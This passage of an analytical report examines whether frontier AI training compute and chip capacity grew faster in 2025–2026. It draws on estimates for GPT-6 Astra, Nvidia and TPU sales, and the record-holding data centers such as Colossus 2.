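| 180 days | 16 | 31 | 23 | 47 |

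Every figure would be a quarter lower at 30% utilization and a quarter higher at 50%. The estimates in the table differ ninefold with utilization fixed, and would differ by more if it varied.

Extending the GPT-3 line to September 2026 gives 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP at 4x a year and 7 × 10²⁷ at 5x. Astra would reach the 4x line with about 100 days of 8-bit training on 100,000 chips, or about 210 days in 16-bit. To reach the 5x line, the same chips would have had to train in 8-bit for more than 400 days, which is longer than the time since GPT-5 came out and close to the 14-month upper limit that Epoch AI calculated for a sensible run. The largest figure in the table is about two thirds of the 5x figure.

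All these estimates leave out reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. Brockman said much of the compute for Astra went into safety and alignment, but gave no amount. The later stages would have had to use as much compute as pretraining to lift the central estimate of 9 × 10²⁶ to the 4x line. This is possible, though the older figures that define the trend consist almost entirely of pretraining compute.

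Growth since Grok 3 is a better measure of the trend in 2025 and 2026 than the average since 2020. Astra came out about a year and a half after Grok 3. If it used 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the compute of the largest known run grew about 1.5x a year over that period. If it was trained in 8-bit precision, growth was about 2.4x a year for a 100-day run and about 3.5x for a 180-day run. Only the largest figure in the table, 4.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, gives a rate within the earlier range of 4–5x a year, so none of these cases shows an acceleration.

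OpenAI's growth is harder to judge because it depends on how much compute GPT-4.5 used. If GPT-4.5 used 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the estimate based on benchmark scores, then the central estimate for Astra implies that the compute for OpenAI's largest run grew about 5.5x a year, a slight acceleration. If it used 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the upper limit based on spending data, growth slowed to 1.8x a year.

Astra was OpenAI's largest run, but Google, Anthropic or SpaceXAI may have done a larger one. If so, comparing Astra with Grok 3 understates the growth in frontier training compute.

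### Reconstructing the frontier from hardware

An analyst can estimate the largest training run a leading lab could have made each year with the chips it had, rather than the compute used for individual models. This method requires the size of the biggest training cluster and the speed of its chips. For every year, the table assumes a three-month run at 40% utilization, with 8-bit arithmetic on every chip that supports it.

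| Year of release | Assumed cluster | Power for the computers | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 20,000–25,000 A100s (16-bit only) | 20 MW | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| 2024 | 32,000 H100s | 50 MW | 2 × 10²⁶ |
| 2025 | 100,000 H100s | 150 MW | 6 × 10²⁶ |
| 2026 | 200,000 H100s, or 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips | 300 MW | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |

The first row relies on rumours about GPT-4. The 2024 row corresponds to a single building at a Microsoft site in Arizona. The 2026 row assumes that a leading lab had 1–2 GW of total computing capacity at the end of 2025 and could reserve about 300 MW of it for pretraining.

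From 2023 to 2026, compute in this reconstruction grows about 60-fold, or 4x a year. It rises almost 10x in 2024, 3x in 2025 and a little over 2x in 2026. Part of the 2024 increase comes from the switch to 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the speed of an H100 and can happen only once. Without that switch, growth would average about 3.1x a year.

This method assumes that every model trained for three months, so it can't detect longer training runs. If runs became 1.4x longer each year, as Epoch AI found for large language models since 2020, hardware growth of 4x a year would mean that training compute grew 5.6x a year. If runs have stopped getting longer, the two rates are the same.

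For OpenAI's models of 2024 and early 2025, compute estimates based on hardware are much higher than those based on benchmarks. If the 2024 cluster trained GPT-4o, that model could have used 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about five times Epoch AI's estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁵. If the 2025 cluster trained GPT-4.5, that model could have used 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than nine times the benchmark estimate. The 2025 hardware estimate also exceeds the maximum implied by OpenAI's estimated spending, although allowing 8-bit arithmetic in the spending calculation would double that maximum and remove the conflict.

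The choice of method affects the estimated trend as well as the estimated size of each model. The hardware method gives higher estimates for 2024 and 2025, which leaves less growth into 2026 and points to a slowdown that year. The benchmark method gives lower estimates for the earlier OpenAI models, which makes the company's recent growth look steeper.

Neither method is clearly better for these two models. A cluster's capacity limits how much compute a lab could have used, but the lab may choose a smaller run, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. Benchmark scores are measured on the actual model, but they can't separate the effect of more compute from that of better data and algorithms.

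Astra provides a partial check on the reconstruction. Its 100,000 Blackwell GPUs, running for three months in 8-bit arithmetic, would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations. This is close to the 1.3 × 10²⁷ in the 2026 row, which assumed twice as many older, slower chips. Both calculations assume the same duration, format and utilization, so the comparison checks only the size of the cluster.

The same approach gives about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a model released in 2027, almost five times the 2026 figure, if a lab can use 1 GW of Blackwell chips in a single run. The increase in 2026 could therefore be small because labs cannot yet train on complete gigawatt sites, and the next large increase could come once they can.

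### Why the known record stopped rising

Epoch AI's summary of its main findings lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run. The summary links to a dataset on which labs use which chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) announced that dataset on 9 September 2026, so Grok 4 was still listed 14 months after its release. The entry may be out of date. The same summary lists an Anthropic and Amazon site as the largest data center, with about 700,000 H100-equivalents, less than half the capacity that Epoch AI credited to Colossus 2 in November.

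The record also went 14 months without growing between December 2023, when Gemini Ultra set it at about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and February 2025, when Grok 3 appeared. None of the models released in between that Epoch AI could estimate used more training compute. Grok 3 then raised the record ninefold, or about 6.4x a year over the gap. An analyst who saw no growth for more than a year in January 2025 would have seen an acceleration a month later.

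The record also depends on which companies disclose enough to allow an estimate. On Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, none of the nine estimates with the highest precision rating is for a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Eight of the list's 33 models have no compute estimate, including three from 2025: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Epoch AI placed these eight above 10²⁵ FLOP because they performed well and their developers had enough chips.

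Training compute is hard to estimate from benchmark scores for the newest models. Epoch AI doesn't use this method for reasoning models, because they also gain from the compute they use while answering, so their scores are not a reliable guide to training compute. It also didn't use the method for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the models used to fit the curves. Algorithms had improved in the meantime, so the estimate would probably have been too high. The best models also score near the maximum on many benchmarks, and such scores can only indicate a minimum for training compute. Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

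In *Frontier training compute*, Poleg plots the largest training compute estimate to date in Epoch AI's database, and warns that recent and undisclosed figures are uncertain and may change. Such a line stays level until someone estimates the compute of a larger training run, even if labs have already completed larger ones, so missing estimates can look like a halt in growth.

If the largest training run grew 5x a year after Grok 4, it would have reached 3.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026. At 2x a year it would have reached 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and with no growth it would have stayed at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If labs disclosed nothing after Grok 4, the largest known run would still be 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in all three cases, so a flat record is not by itself evidence of a slowdown.

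The chip count for Astra rules out the last of the three cases, unless the run was very short or used its chips poorly. Even 60 days of 16-bit training at 40% utilization would slightly exceed Grok 4, and the central estimate is almost twice as large. So at least part of the flat stretch is due to missing estimates. Slower growth probably contributed too, because most of the plausible figures for Astra are below the 4x line, but the only evidence for this is one company's run, and its compute is uncertain by about tenfold.

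A hardware shortage wouldn't explain a complete halt. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that by December 2025 the largest data center could do more than 20 training runs the size of GPT-4 each month, using 16-bit speeds. At 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, that is over 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP a month, or about 1.4 × 10²⁷ in 100 days. A developer with access to the whole site could have used almost three times Grok 4's training compute in that time.

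Counting large models doesn't settle the matter either. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected that there would be about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 if earlier trends continued, with about 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. Its list from mid-2025 contained only Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4, and the inclusion of Claude Opus 4 was speculative. But the projection covers only models whose compute Epoch AI can estimate, and even in 2023 it could do so for only 44 of the 70 notable base models. If that share has fallen since then, the count will understate growth in the number of large models.

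Missing compute estimates also limit what the headline figure of 5x a year can show about 2026. The figure is the slope of a line fitted to models since 2020 that have compute estimates, so a large model without an estimate has no effect on it. Even with complete data, the line averages out recent changes. If models were spread evenly since 2020, a fall in growth from 5x to 3x a year in the last two years would lower the fitted rate only to about 4.5x, well inside Epoch AI's interval of 4x to 6x.

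## Chip sales and installed capacity

Chip sales are easier to track than training runs because chip companies report their revenue every quarter. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and chips designed by Google and Amazon provide much of the rest. A faster buildup of computing power should therefore appear in a few companies' accounts, even if the labs disclose nothing about their models.

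### From revenue to H100-equivalents

Chip companies rarely say how many chips they sell, so analysts estimate the number from revenue. For Nvidia, Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses executives' comments to split the company's reported computing hardware revenue among chip models. It then divides each model's revenue by its estimated price to get the number of chips, and multiplies that number by the chip's rated speed relative to an H100 to get H100-equivalents (H100e). For January to March 2025, for example, about $19.3 billion in B200 sales at $37,000 each comes to 521,000 chips. The B200 has 2.53 times the rated speed of an H100, so these chips equal 1.32 million H100e.

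Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that by October 2025 the company had sold, outside China, 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. The model estimates 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million Blackwell chips. Using Huang's numbers instead would add about 0.9 million H100e, or around 5% of the world total.

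Estimates for Google's chips, called TPUs, involve more guesswork. Google pays Broadcom, another chip company, to turn its designs into finished chips. The researchers estimate how much of Broadcom's AI revenue comes from Google and divide that by a chip price calculated from production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. At a 60% margin, a chip that costs $1,000 to make would sell for $2,500. They also have to estimate which TPU models Google bought each quarter, and the result is sensitive to that estimate. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, new assumptions in January 2026 raised the estimated computing power of TPUs by 36% but the estimated number of chips by only 5%.

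Estimates for Amazon and Huawei are even weaker. In March 2026 the researchers cut their estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million after the company disclosed its own number. Their estimate of Huawei's 2025 output, about 800,000 chips, relies on outside analysts. The US Commerce Department's figure was 200,000, though it may cover only chips made entirely in China.

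These errors affect the growth rate less than the total. If a price estimate is 20% too high in every quarter, the total is too low but its growth rate is correct. The Trainium2 correction removed about 0.7 million H100e, less than 5% of the world total. Epoch AI's data is also fairly close to an independent estimate of the market's value. TechInsights' *Narrative* (2026) puts sales of AI processors and accelerator cards at $58 billion in the third quarter of 2025, and the chips Epoch AI counts for that quarter were worth about $51 billion at the prices in its database.

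### From sale to operation

A chip doesn't add to operating capacity until someone has built it into a server and installed it in a data center. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that this takes between half a quarter and two quarters. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks.

A constant delay between selling chips and operating them reduces operating capacity but not its growth rate. If sold capacity grows 3x a year, a delay of one quarter makes operating capacity about 24% lower than sold capacity at any date. When the delay changes, the growth rate changes too. If the delay fell from two quarters to one over a year, operating capacity would grow almost 4x that year, while sold capacity would grow 3x.

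Operating capacity may have grown unusually fast in the second half of 2025 without any acceleration in chip sales. Early that year, overheating reportedly delayed many installations of Nvidia's GB200 racks for months after cloud companies had received them. Once the companies fixed the problem, they could install the backlog along with new deliveries.

### New capacity since the 2023 surge

The table adds up Epoch AI's quarterly estimates from January 2026. The last column covers only Nvidia and Google, because the data for other makers begin in 2024 and would exaggerate that year's growth.

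| Quarter | New capacity, all makers covered (million H100e) | Growth over a year earlier, Nvidia and Google |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2023 | 0.53 | 5.9x |
| Q1 2024 | 0.92 | 5.9x |
| Q2 2024 | 1.12 | 3.4x |
| Q3 2024 | 1.36 | 2.6x |
| Q4 2024 | 1.90 | 2.9x |
| Q1 2025 | 2.72 | 3.1x |
| Q2 2025 | 3.05 | 3.1x |
| Q3 2025 | 3.89 | 3.1x |

The surge followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, when companies rushed to buy the new H100. By the third quarter of 2024, growth had fallen to less than half its peak. It then rose to 3.1x and stayed there for three quarters. On its own, this rise looks like a modest acceleration in 2025.

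Most of that rise came from the switch to Blackwell. Nvidia sold just over a million AI chips in the third quarter of 2024 and about the same number a year later, but the total computing power sold in the quarter rose 2.9x. By then most of the chips were Blackwells, each with the computing power of about two and a half H100s.

Spending on chips grew more slowly than computing power. At the database's prices, chip sales rose from about $29 billion in the third quarter of 2024 to $51 billion a year later, or 1.8x. Each dollar therefore bought about 1.6x as much computing power, well above the usual improvement, which Epoch AI puts at roughly 30% a year. A new chip generation can provide such a gain only once, so growth should slow after buyers have switched to it, unless their spending starts to grow faster.

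Data for 2026 are consistent with that. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that new capacity had grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence was not statistically significant. Any further slowdown could also be a temporary lull between chip generations. Nvidia had only recently started shipping Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, and had not recorded any revenue from it by the end of its fiscal quarter in July. If there was such a lull, growth should pick up again once Nvidia records Rubin sales.

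### TPU shipments in 2026

The fastest growth in the late-2026 data comes from Google's chips. Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled from the second to the third quarter, to 2 million H100 equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The number of chips rose about 65%, to roughly 800,000, and a shift to more powerful TPUs accounts for the rest.

TPU shipments, measured in H100e, grew about 2.5x in the year to the third quarter of 2026, much less than the 16x that doubling every quarter would produce. Epoch AI's database gives about 0.8 million H100e for the third quarter of 2025. Shipments had reached only 1 million by the second quarter of 2026, and then jumped. The number of chips barely changed over the year, rising from about 780,000 to 800,000.

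Growth looks faster when measured by Broadcom's revenue. TIKR reported that the company's shipments of custom AI chips, which include TPUs and chips for OpenAI and Meta, grew more than 3.5x in a year and made up 73% of its $16.7 billion in AI revenue. But the chips have become more expensive. Epoch AI estimates prices of about $4,100 for the TPU v6e, Google's main model in 2025, and $11,700 for its successor, the v7. The v7 costs almost three times as much but has only 2.5 times the rated speed, so revenue from TPUs rose faster than computing power.

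TPUs made up about a fifth of new capacity in the third quarter of 2025. If total new capacity has grown 2.5x since then, it would be almost 10 million H100e a quarter, and the 2 million from TPUs would again be about a fifth. The jump in TPU shipments would then be consistent with Google's chips keeping the same share of a growing market.

The next few quarters could be stronger. Broadcom has started shipping Google's next model, the TPU 8i, and OpenAI's first custom chip, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* reported that the company expects AI chip revenue of $21.7 billion in the following quarter. That would be a 30% rise in three months, equivalent to about 2.9x a year.

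### Why published growth rates differ

In February 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown 2.3x a year since 2019 (90% interval 2.2x to 2.5x). In January 2026 it put growth across all the makers it tracks at 3.3x a year since 2022 (interval 2.7x to 4.1x). These figures and the 2.5x from October 2026 measure different things, so they do not by themselves show that growth sped up and then slowed.

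The choice of period makes the biggest difference. A trend line that starts in 2022 begins just before the surge and includes all of it. Starting in 2019 adds several slower years, and starting in 2024 leaves out most of the surge.

The estimates also use different quantities. For the 2.3x estimate, the researchers added up all of Nvidia's past sales, allowed three months for installation and deducted chips that had probably failed. The 3.3x estimate is described as growth in total available capacity, but they fitted it to the computing power sold each quarter, which is new capacity. New and total capacity grow at the same rate only when growth has been steady for years.

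The estimated growth rate is also higher because the data add more chipmakers partway through. AMD, Amazon and Huawei enter in the first quarter of 2024 with about 25% of that quarter's new capacity. A trend line fitted to the complete quarters up to September 2025 gives growth of 3.9x a year for all makers, compared with 3.5x for Nvidia and Google alone. Including the last quarter of 2025 lowers the rate for all makers to 3.4x, close to the published figure, but the Nvidia data for that quarter stop in October.

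The number format has little effect. The 2.3x figure is based on 16-bit speeds and the other two on 8-bit speeds, but chips' relative speeds are usually about the same in both. Nvidia's older A100, for example, has about 32% of an H100's speed in either format.

The February 2025 estimate and the later sales database give nearly the same total for Nvidia. The February estimate is 3.9 × 10²¹ FLOP/s at the end of 2024, or about 3.9 million H100s. With the same three-month delay, the sales database shows 3.5 million H100e sold from the start of 2022 to September 2024. Older chips add about 0.3 million, which brings the total to 3.8 million. So the growth rates differ mainly because the researchers fitted the trend differently, not because they disagree about the number of chips.

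### How a surge affects installed capacity

If owners retire no chips, the annual growth factor of installed capacity is

Gₜ = 1 + Nₜ / Sₜ₋₁

where Nₜ is the new capacity sold in year t and Sₜ₋₁ is the installed capacity at the end of the year before.

The next table starts in 2022 with sales of 1 unit and an installed capacity of 1.77 units, the total that would have built up if sales had long been growing 2.3x a year. Sales then grow 6x in 2023 and 2.5x in every later year.

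| Year | New capacity | Growth | Installed capacity | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | | 1.77 | |
| 2023 | 6 | 6x | 7.77 | 4.39x |
| 2024 | 15 | 2.5x | 22.8 | 2.93x |
| 2025 | 37.5 | 2.5x | 60.3 | 2.65x |
| 2026 | 93.8 | 2.5x | 154 | 2.56x |
| 2027 | 234 | 2.5x | 388 | 2.52x |

Installed capacity grows 2.93x in the year after the surge, although sales grow only 2.5x. The gap between the two rates then shrinks by more than half each year, because chips from before the surge become a negligible part of the total. Growth in installed capacity therefore slows every year from 2024 to 2027, even though sales keep growing at the same rate.

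Actual installed capacity followed a similar pattern. Sales since 2022 totaled about 6.9 million H100e by the end of 2024. About 13 million more were sold in 2025, nearly tripling the total to roughly 20 million. New capacity grew 2.7x in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

If annual sales grow 2.5x in 2026, manufacturers will sell about 33 million H100e, and installed capacity will rise from 20 million to 53 million, or 2.6x. Slower growth in installed capacity than in 2025 would therefore be normal. For installed capacity to triple again, manufacturers would have to sell 40 million H100e, about 3.1x as many as in 2025.

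### Testing for a change in 2025 and 2026

Chip sales can reveal much smaller changes in growth than two years of training runs can. A line fitted to just the seven complete quarters from January 2024 to September 2025 shows new capacity growing 2.7x a year, with a 90% interval of about 2.5x to 3.0x.

The true uncertainty is somewhat larger because the researchers spread some annual totals evenly over quarters and convert Nvidia's fiscal quarters into calendar quarters by assuming constant sales within each one. Both steps artificially smooth the data. A lasting rise from 2.5x to 4x a year should still be easy to see. The largest deviation from the trend is in the first quarter of 2025, when Blackwell sales were rising quickly and new capacity was about 12% above it.

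Nvidia's installed capacity, measured by total chip sales, grew slightly faster in 2025 than in the previous three years, but the difference is far too small to count as an acceleration. The total rose from 0.3 million H100e at the end of 2021 to about 5 million at the end of 2024, an average of about 2.5x a year. Epoch AI estimates that it had passed 13 million by the end of 2025, which is growth of about 2.6x that year.

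The most recent annual figure also suggests steady or slightly slower growth. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6x in a year. That matches the growth in installed capacity expected if new capacity grows 2.5x. It is also a little below the 2025 growth rates of 2.7x for new capacity and roughly 3x for installed capacity.

The chip data therefore show one clear acceleration, in 2023, followed by a return to slower growth during 2024. Blackwell raised growth for a while in 2025. Growth so far in 2026 does not appear to have risen above the rate of the previous two years, and it may have fallen.

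### Who uses the chips

Sales data show how much computing power exists but not who uses it. At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71% of the world's AI computing power, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. But they rent much of it to others, and the leading AI labs together probably used less than half of the world total. Google says about half of its computing power for machine learning goes to its cloud business. Meta uses many of its chips to choose which posts and ads people see on its apps.

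Sales data also don't separate training from inference, since the same chip can train a model one week and answer customers' questions the next.

Steady growth in chip sales doesn't rule out an acceleration in frontier training compute. The 100,000 Blackwell GPUs that OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra are equivalent to about 250,000 H100s, or 1.3% of all the computing power sold by the end of 2025. A lab could double such a run by using another 1.3% of that total, with no visible effect on global sales.

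## The largest data centers and clusters

A frontier training run needs tens or hundreds of thousands of chips with fast connections between them, and the simplest way to connect them is to put them on one site. The size of the largest sites therefore indicates the scale of frontier training better than total chip sales do. Companies can keep a training run secret, but a site that uses hundreds of megawatts needs cooling equipment, generators and a substation, which are visible in satellite images.

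### Estimating capacity from outside

Epoch AI finds most sites through news reports, company announcements and satellite images. Images of a site taken over time show when builders cleared the land, finished the roofs and installed the cooling equipment.

The cooling equipment gives a first estimate of power, because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. Epoch AI fitted a model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, which predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its size and its fans. The researchers then count the units and calculate:

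IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

IT power is the power available to the computing hardware alone, and the overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. For a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the model estimated the total capacity of seven cooling towers at 210.5 MW. A permit's figure for how much water the towers could handle implies almost exactly the same capacity.

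To estimate computing capacity from power, the researchers need to know the type of chip. If the owner hasn't disclosed it, they infer it from estimates of what the company was buying one quarter earlier. They divide IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of server and network power, and convert the resulting number of chips to H100e.

The evidence for Colossus 2 is better than for most sites because SpaceX disclosed chip numbers before its stock market listing. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, the first cluster had about 110,000 GB200 processors and used 210 MW. Adding 14% for other computing equipment gives 239 MW of IT power. At 2.53 H100e per processor, the cluster had 278,000 H100e. By June 2026, the disclosed expansions implied 946 MW and 1.11 million H100e. Two checks gave power figures 5–10% below that 946 MW, as the cooling equipment in the images could support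 about 850 MW and the gas turbines about 900 MW.

Epoch AI first estimated 1.5 GW for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Epoch AI had mistaken air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers. The cooling model also doesn't work for Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside. Overall, Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

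Size estimates based on documents can also be wrong. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, cites a utility document from May 2025 showing that the original Colossus site received 150 MW from the grid and had requested another 150 MW. The site also used mobile generators, so its grid supply alone would have understated its size. Permits describe plans, which owners may change, and generators listed as backup sometimes cover much less than a site's peak power.

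A mistake about a site's chips can distort an estimate of its computing capacity as much as a mistake about its power. In Epoch AI's late-2026 estimates, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has a fifth less IT power than Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, but a quarter more computing capacity, because New Carlisle uses Amazon's own chips, which do less computing per watt.

Analysts also disagree about which sites are largest. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* noted that Epoch AI expected New Carlisle to be the first site with 1 GW of IT power, while the research firm SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth. The reasons for such differences are hard to find. SemiAnalysis sells its model to companies and doesn't publish it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Epoch AI publishes its method, but without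 detailed instructions for interpreting satellite images.

### The trend up to early 2025

Pilz and colleagues compiled a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. They included a system if its chips were on one contiguous campus and it had at least 1% of the speed of the fastest AI supercomputer at the time. To measure growth at the frontier, they fitted a line to the 57 systems that ranked in the top ten when they began operating.

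The speed of these leading systems grew 2.5x a year, with a 90% interval of 2.4x to 2.7x. The number of chips grew 1.6x a year (1.5x to 1.8x), as did the speed of each chip (1.5x to 1.7x). In 2019 the leader was Summit, a US government supercomputer with 27,648 Nvidia V100 chips. By March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 newer chips and more than 50 times Summit's speed.

The narrow interval doesn't account for systems missing from the dataset. Pilz and colleagues estimate that they cover only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Coverage is also uneven, with about 43% of Meta's chips included but less than 4% of Google's TPUs. They found a confirmed or plausible supercomputer for only about half of the 25 largest training runs known in March 2025.

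The leading company-owned systems grew 2.7x a year, compared with 1.9x for those of governments and universities. This difference affects any comparison with later data, because companies own every site that has held the record since 2024.

### The record since August 2024

The seven-month doubling time for the largest single data center, or growth of 3.3x a year, comes from Epoch AI's June 2026 history of record-holding sites. The table below adds two later estimates for Colossus 2, and its last column gives the average annual growth since Colossus 1 opened with 100,000 H100e.

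| Date | Largest site | Owner | Capacity (H100e) | Average growth since September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | SpaceXAI | 100,000 | |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | SpaceXAI | 200,000 | 4.5x |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 300,000 | 3.9x |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 370,000 | 3.2x |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 470,000 | 3.3x |
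| February 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 490,000 | 2.9x |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 690,000 | 3.5x |
| May 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 760,000 | 3.2x |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,110,000 | 3.9x |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,500,000 | 3.5x |

Capacity rose 15-fold in just under 2.2 years, or 3.5x a year. This rate depends heavily on the end date. It would be 2.9x a year if measured up to late February 2026 and 3.9x if measured up to mid-June.

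The average growth rate also depends on the latest estimate for Colossus 2. An earlier version of Epoch AI's database listed the site at 1.11 million H100e, and a later version listed it at 1.48 million. If the lower figure still applied in November, average growth would be 3.0x a year.

Epoch AI expects its capacity estimates for record-holding sites to be within a factor of 1.3 of the truth 80% of the time, and its opening dates to be within three months. To measure the effect of these errors, the researchers randomly varied the data 1,000 times, each time reselecting the record-holders and refitting the trend. The middle 90% of the growth estimates ranged from 2.3x to 5.1x a year, which includes the 2.5x that Pilz and colleagues found for earlier systems.

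The record for capacity at a single site may now stop rising for a while. In June, Epoch AI expected no site to have much more capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It expected Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100e by January 2028, which would bring the record's average growth since September 2024 to about 3.0x a year. A flat record in early 2027 would therefore be weak evidence of a lasting slowdown, just as the jump in June 2026 was weak evidence of an acceleration.

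### Did growth speed up?

The growth rates of 2.5x and 3.3x a year cover different groups of sites and use different number formats, so the rise from one to the other is not clear evidence that growth sped up. Pilz and colleagues also published growth rates for company-owned systems alone and for other number formats, which allow a fairer comparison.

| Measure | Period | Growth per year | 90% range |
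|---|---|---|---|
| All leading systems, 16-bit | 2019 to early 2025 | 2.5x | 2.4x–2.7x |
| Company-owned systems, 16-bit | 2019 to early 2025 | 2.7x | 2.5x–2.9x |
| Company-owned systems, fastest format available | 2019 to early 2025 | 3.0x | 2.8x–3.3x |
| Company-owned systems, 8-bit | mid-2021 to early 2025 | 3.2x | 2.8x–3.6x |
| Largest single site, 8-bit | August 2024 to mid-2026 | 3.3x | 2.3x–5.1x |

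Epoch AI's record series uses 8-bit speeds, and all its record-holders belong to companies. The most comparable earlier growth rate is therefore 3.2x a year, and the series shows almost no acceleration relative to that rate.

The 3.2x figure also has a weakness. Because it starts in July 2021, when enough systems in the dataset supported 8-bit arithmetic, it leaves out two years in which the leading system changed little and gives more weight to the boom after ChatGPT. The 3.0x figure covers the whole period, but it counts the switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic as growth. Growth rose by between almost nothing and about a quarter, depending on which of the company figures is the right baseline.

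In their 2025 paper, Pilz and colleagues extended the 2.5x trend from Colossus and projected that the leading system would have 500,000 H100e in June 2026. Colossus 2 had more than twice that by the middle of the month. But they noted that using only company-owned systems would raise their projections. At 3.2x a year, the earlier trend for companies' 8-bit capacity, the 200,000 H100e of March 2025 would grow to about 850,000 by June 2026 and 1.4 million by November. The actual record was 760,000 at the start of June, 1.11 million two weeks later and 1.5 million in November, so the largest site has stayed close to that trend.

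Electric power is a useful check because it measures a site's physical size, which better chips don't inflate. In September 2026 Epoch AI found that the record for IT power at a single site had doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or 2.3x a year. Pilz and colleagues had found growth of 2.0x a year for all leading systems and 2.2x (interval 2.0x to 2.4x) for company-owned ones. The record in August 2024 was 237 MW, at Google's site in Papillion, Nebraska. Growth from that record to the latest estimate for Colossus 2, 1,246 MW, is only about 2.1x a year.

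Measured by power, companies' largest sites have therefore been growing at about the same pace as before. The rest of the growth in computing capacity comes from chips that do more computing per watt. If capacity grows 3.3x a year and power 2.3x, computing per watt improves about 1.4x a year, compared with 1.3x in the earlier data.

One comparison, taken at face value, does suggest that growth sped up sharply in 2024. The 2025 paper lists the leading system at several dates. The leading system's speed rose from about 3,500 H100e in June 2019 to 24,600 in June 2024, or only 1.5x a year, and then rose eightfold in nine months with Colossus.

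Much of this is probably due to missing sites. Epoch AI now estimates that Papillion had 80,000 H100e in August 2024, more than three times as many as the Meta system that led the list two months earlier. Pilz and colleagues found few of Google's chips and may have missed other large company systems. The early leaders were also mostly government machines for scientific research, which are a poor baseline for company sites built to train and run AI models.

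The newer series has only two data points before 2025, three weeks apart, so it can't show whether growth changed that year. The record grew 3.3x a year from September 2024 to December 2025 and 3.8x a year from then to November 2026. This difference is weak evidence of a speedup, because an error of 1.3x in the last estimate alone would put the second figure anywhere from 2.8x to 5.2x.

Starting the series in August 2024 probably doesn't exaggerate growth, because Colossus 1 set a record when it opened, and a high starting point lowers the growth measured afterwards. Starting just before a jump would raise it. From Meta's 24,600 H100e in June 2024 to Colossus 2 in November 2026, growth would be about 5.5x a year, but that figure depends on the incomplete list of earlier systems.

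The definition of a site also differs. Pilz and colleagues required a contiguous campus. Epoch AI groups buildings that share a hardware owner or operator and are usually less than 10 km apart, whether or not a network connects them. Meta's Prometheus has more than one site in the New Albany, Ohio, area, so the stricter rule might split it into smaller systems.

A consistent series would need the same definition of a site and the same number format from 2021 or earlier. It should follow the ten largest company sites at each date, because a trend based only on the largest site depends too much on one estimate. Most importantly, it would need better data on sites that opened before 2024, especially Google's. Epoch AI's database covered about 46% of the world's operating AI capacity in December 2026 (90% interval 30% to 79%), but it mostly leaves out these older sites. Researchers would also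 have to apply new information to past dates, so that a correction to one site doesn't look like growth.

Until such a series exists, the best estimate is that the capacity of companies' largest sites grew about 3x a year before 2025 and slightly faster afterwards. The data are too weak to show that this small increase is real, but they make a very large one, such as a doubling of the annual growth factor, unlikely.

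### Larger sites and larger training runs

A developer rarely has a whole record-setting site available for one training run. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 2, but Epoch AI also lists Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as users. SpaceX's IPO filing disclosed a computing contract with Anthropic worth $1.25 billion a month, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*. When an owner rents out chips, the site's capacity can grow without any increase in the owner's training runs.

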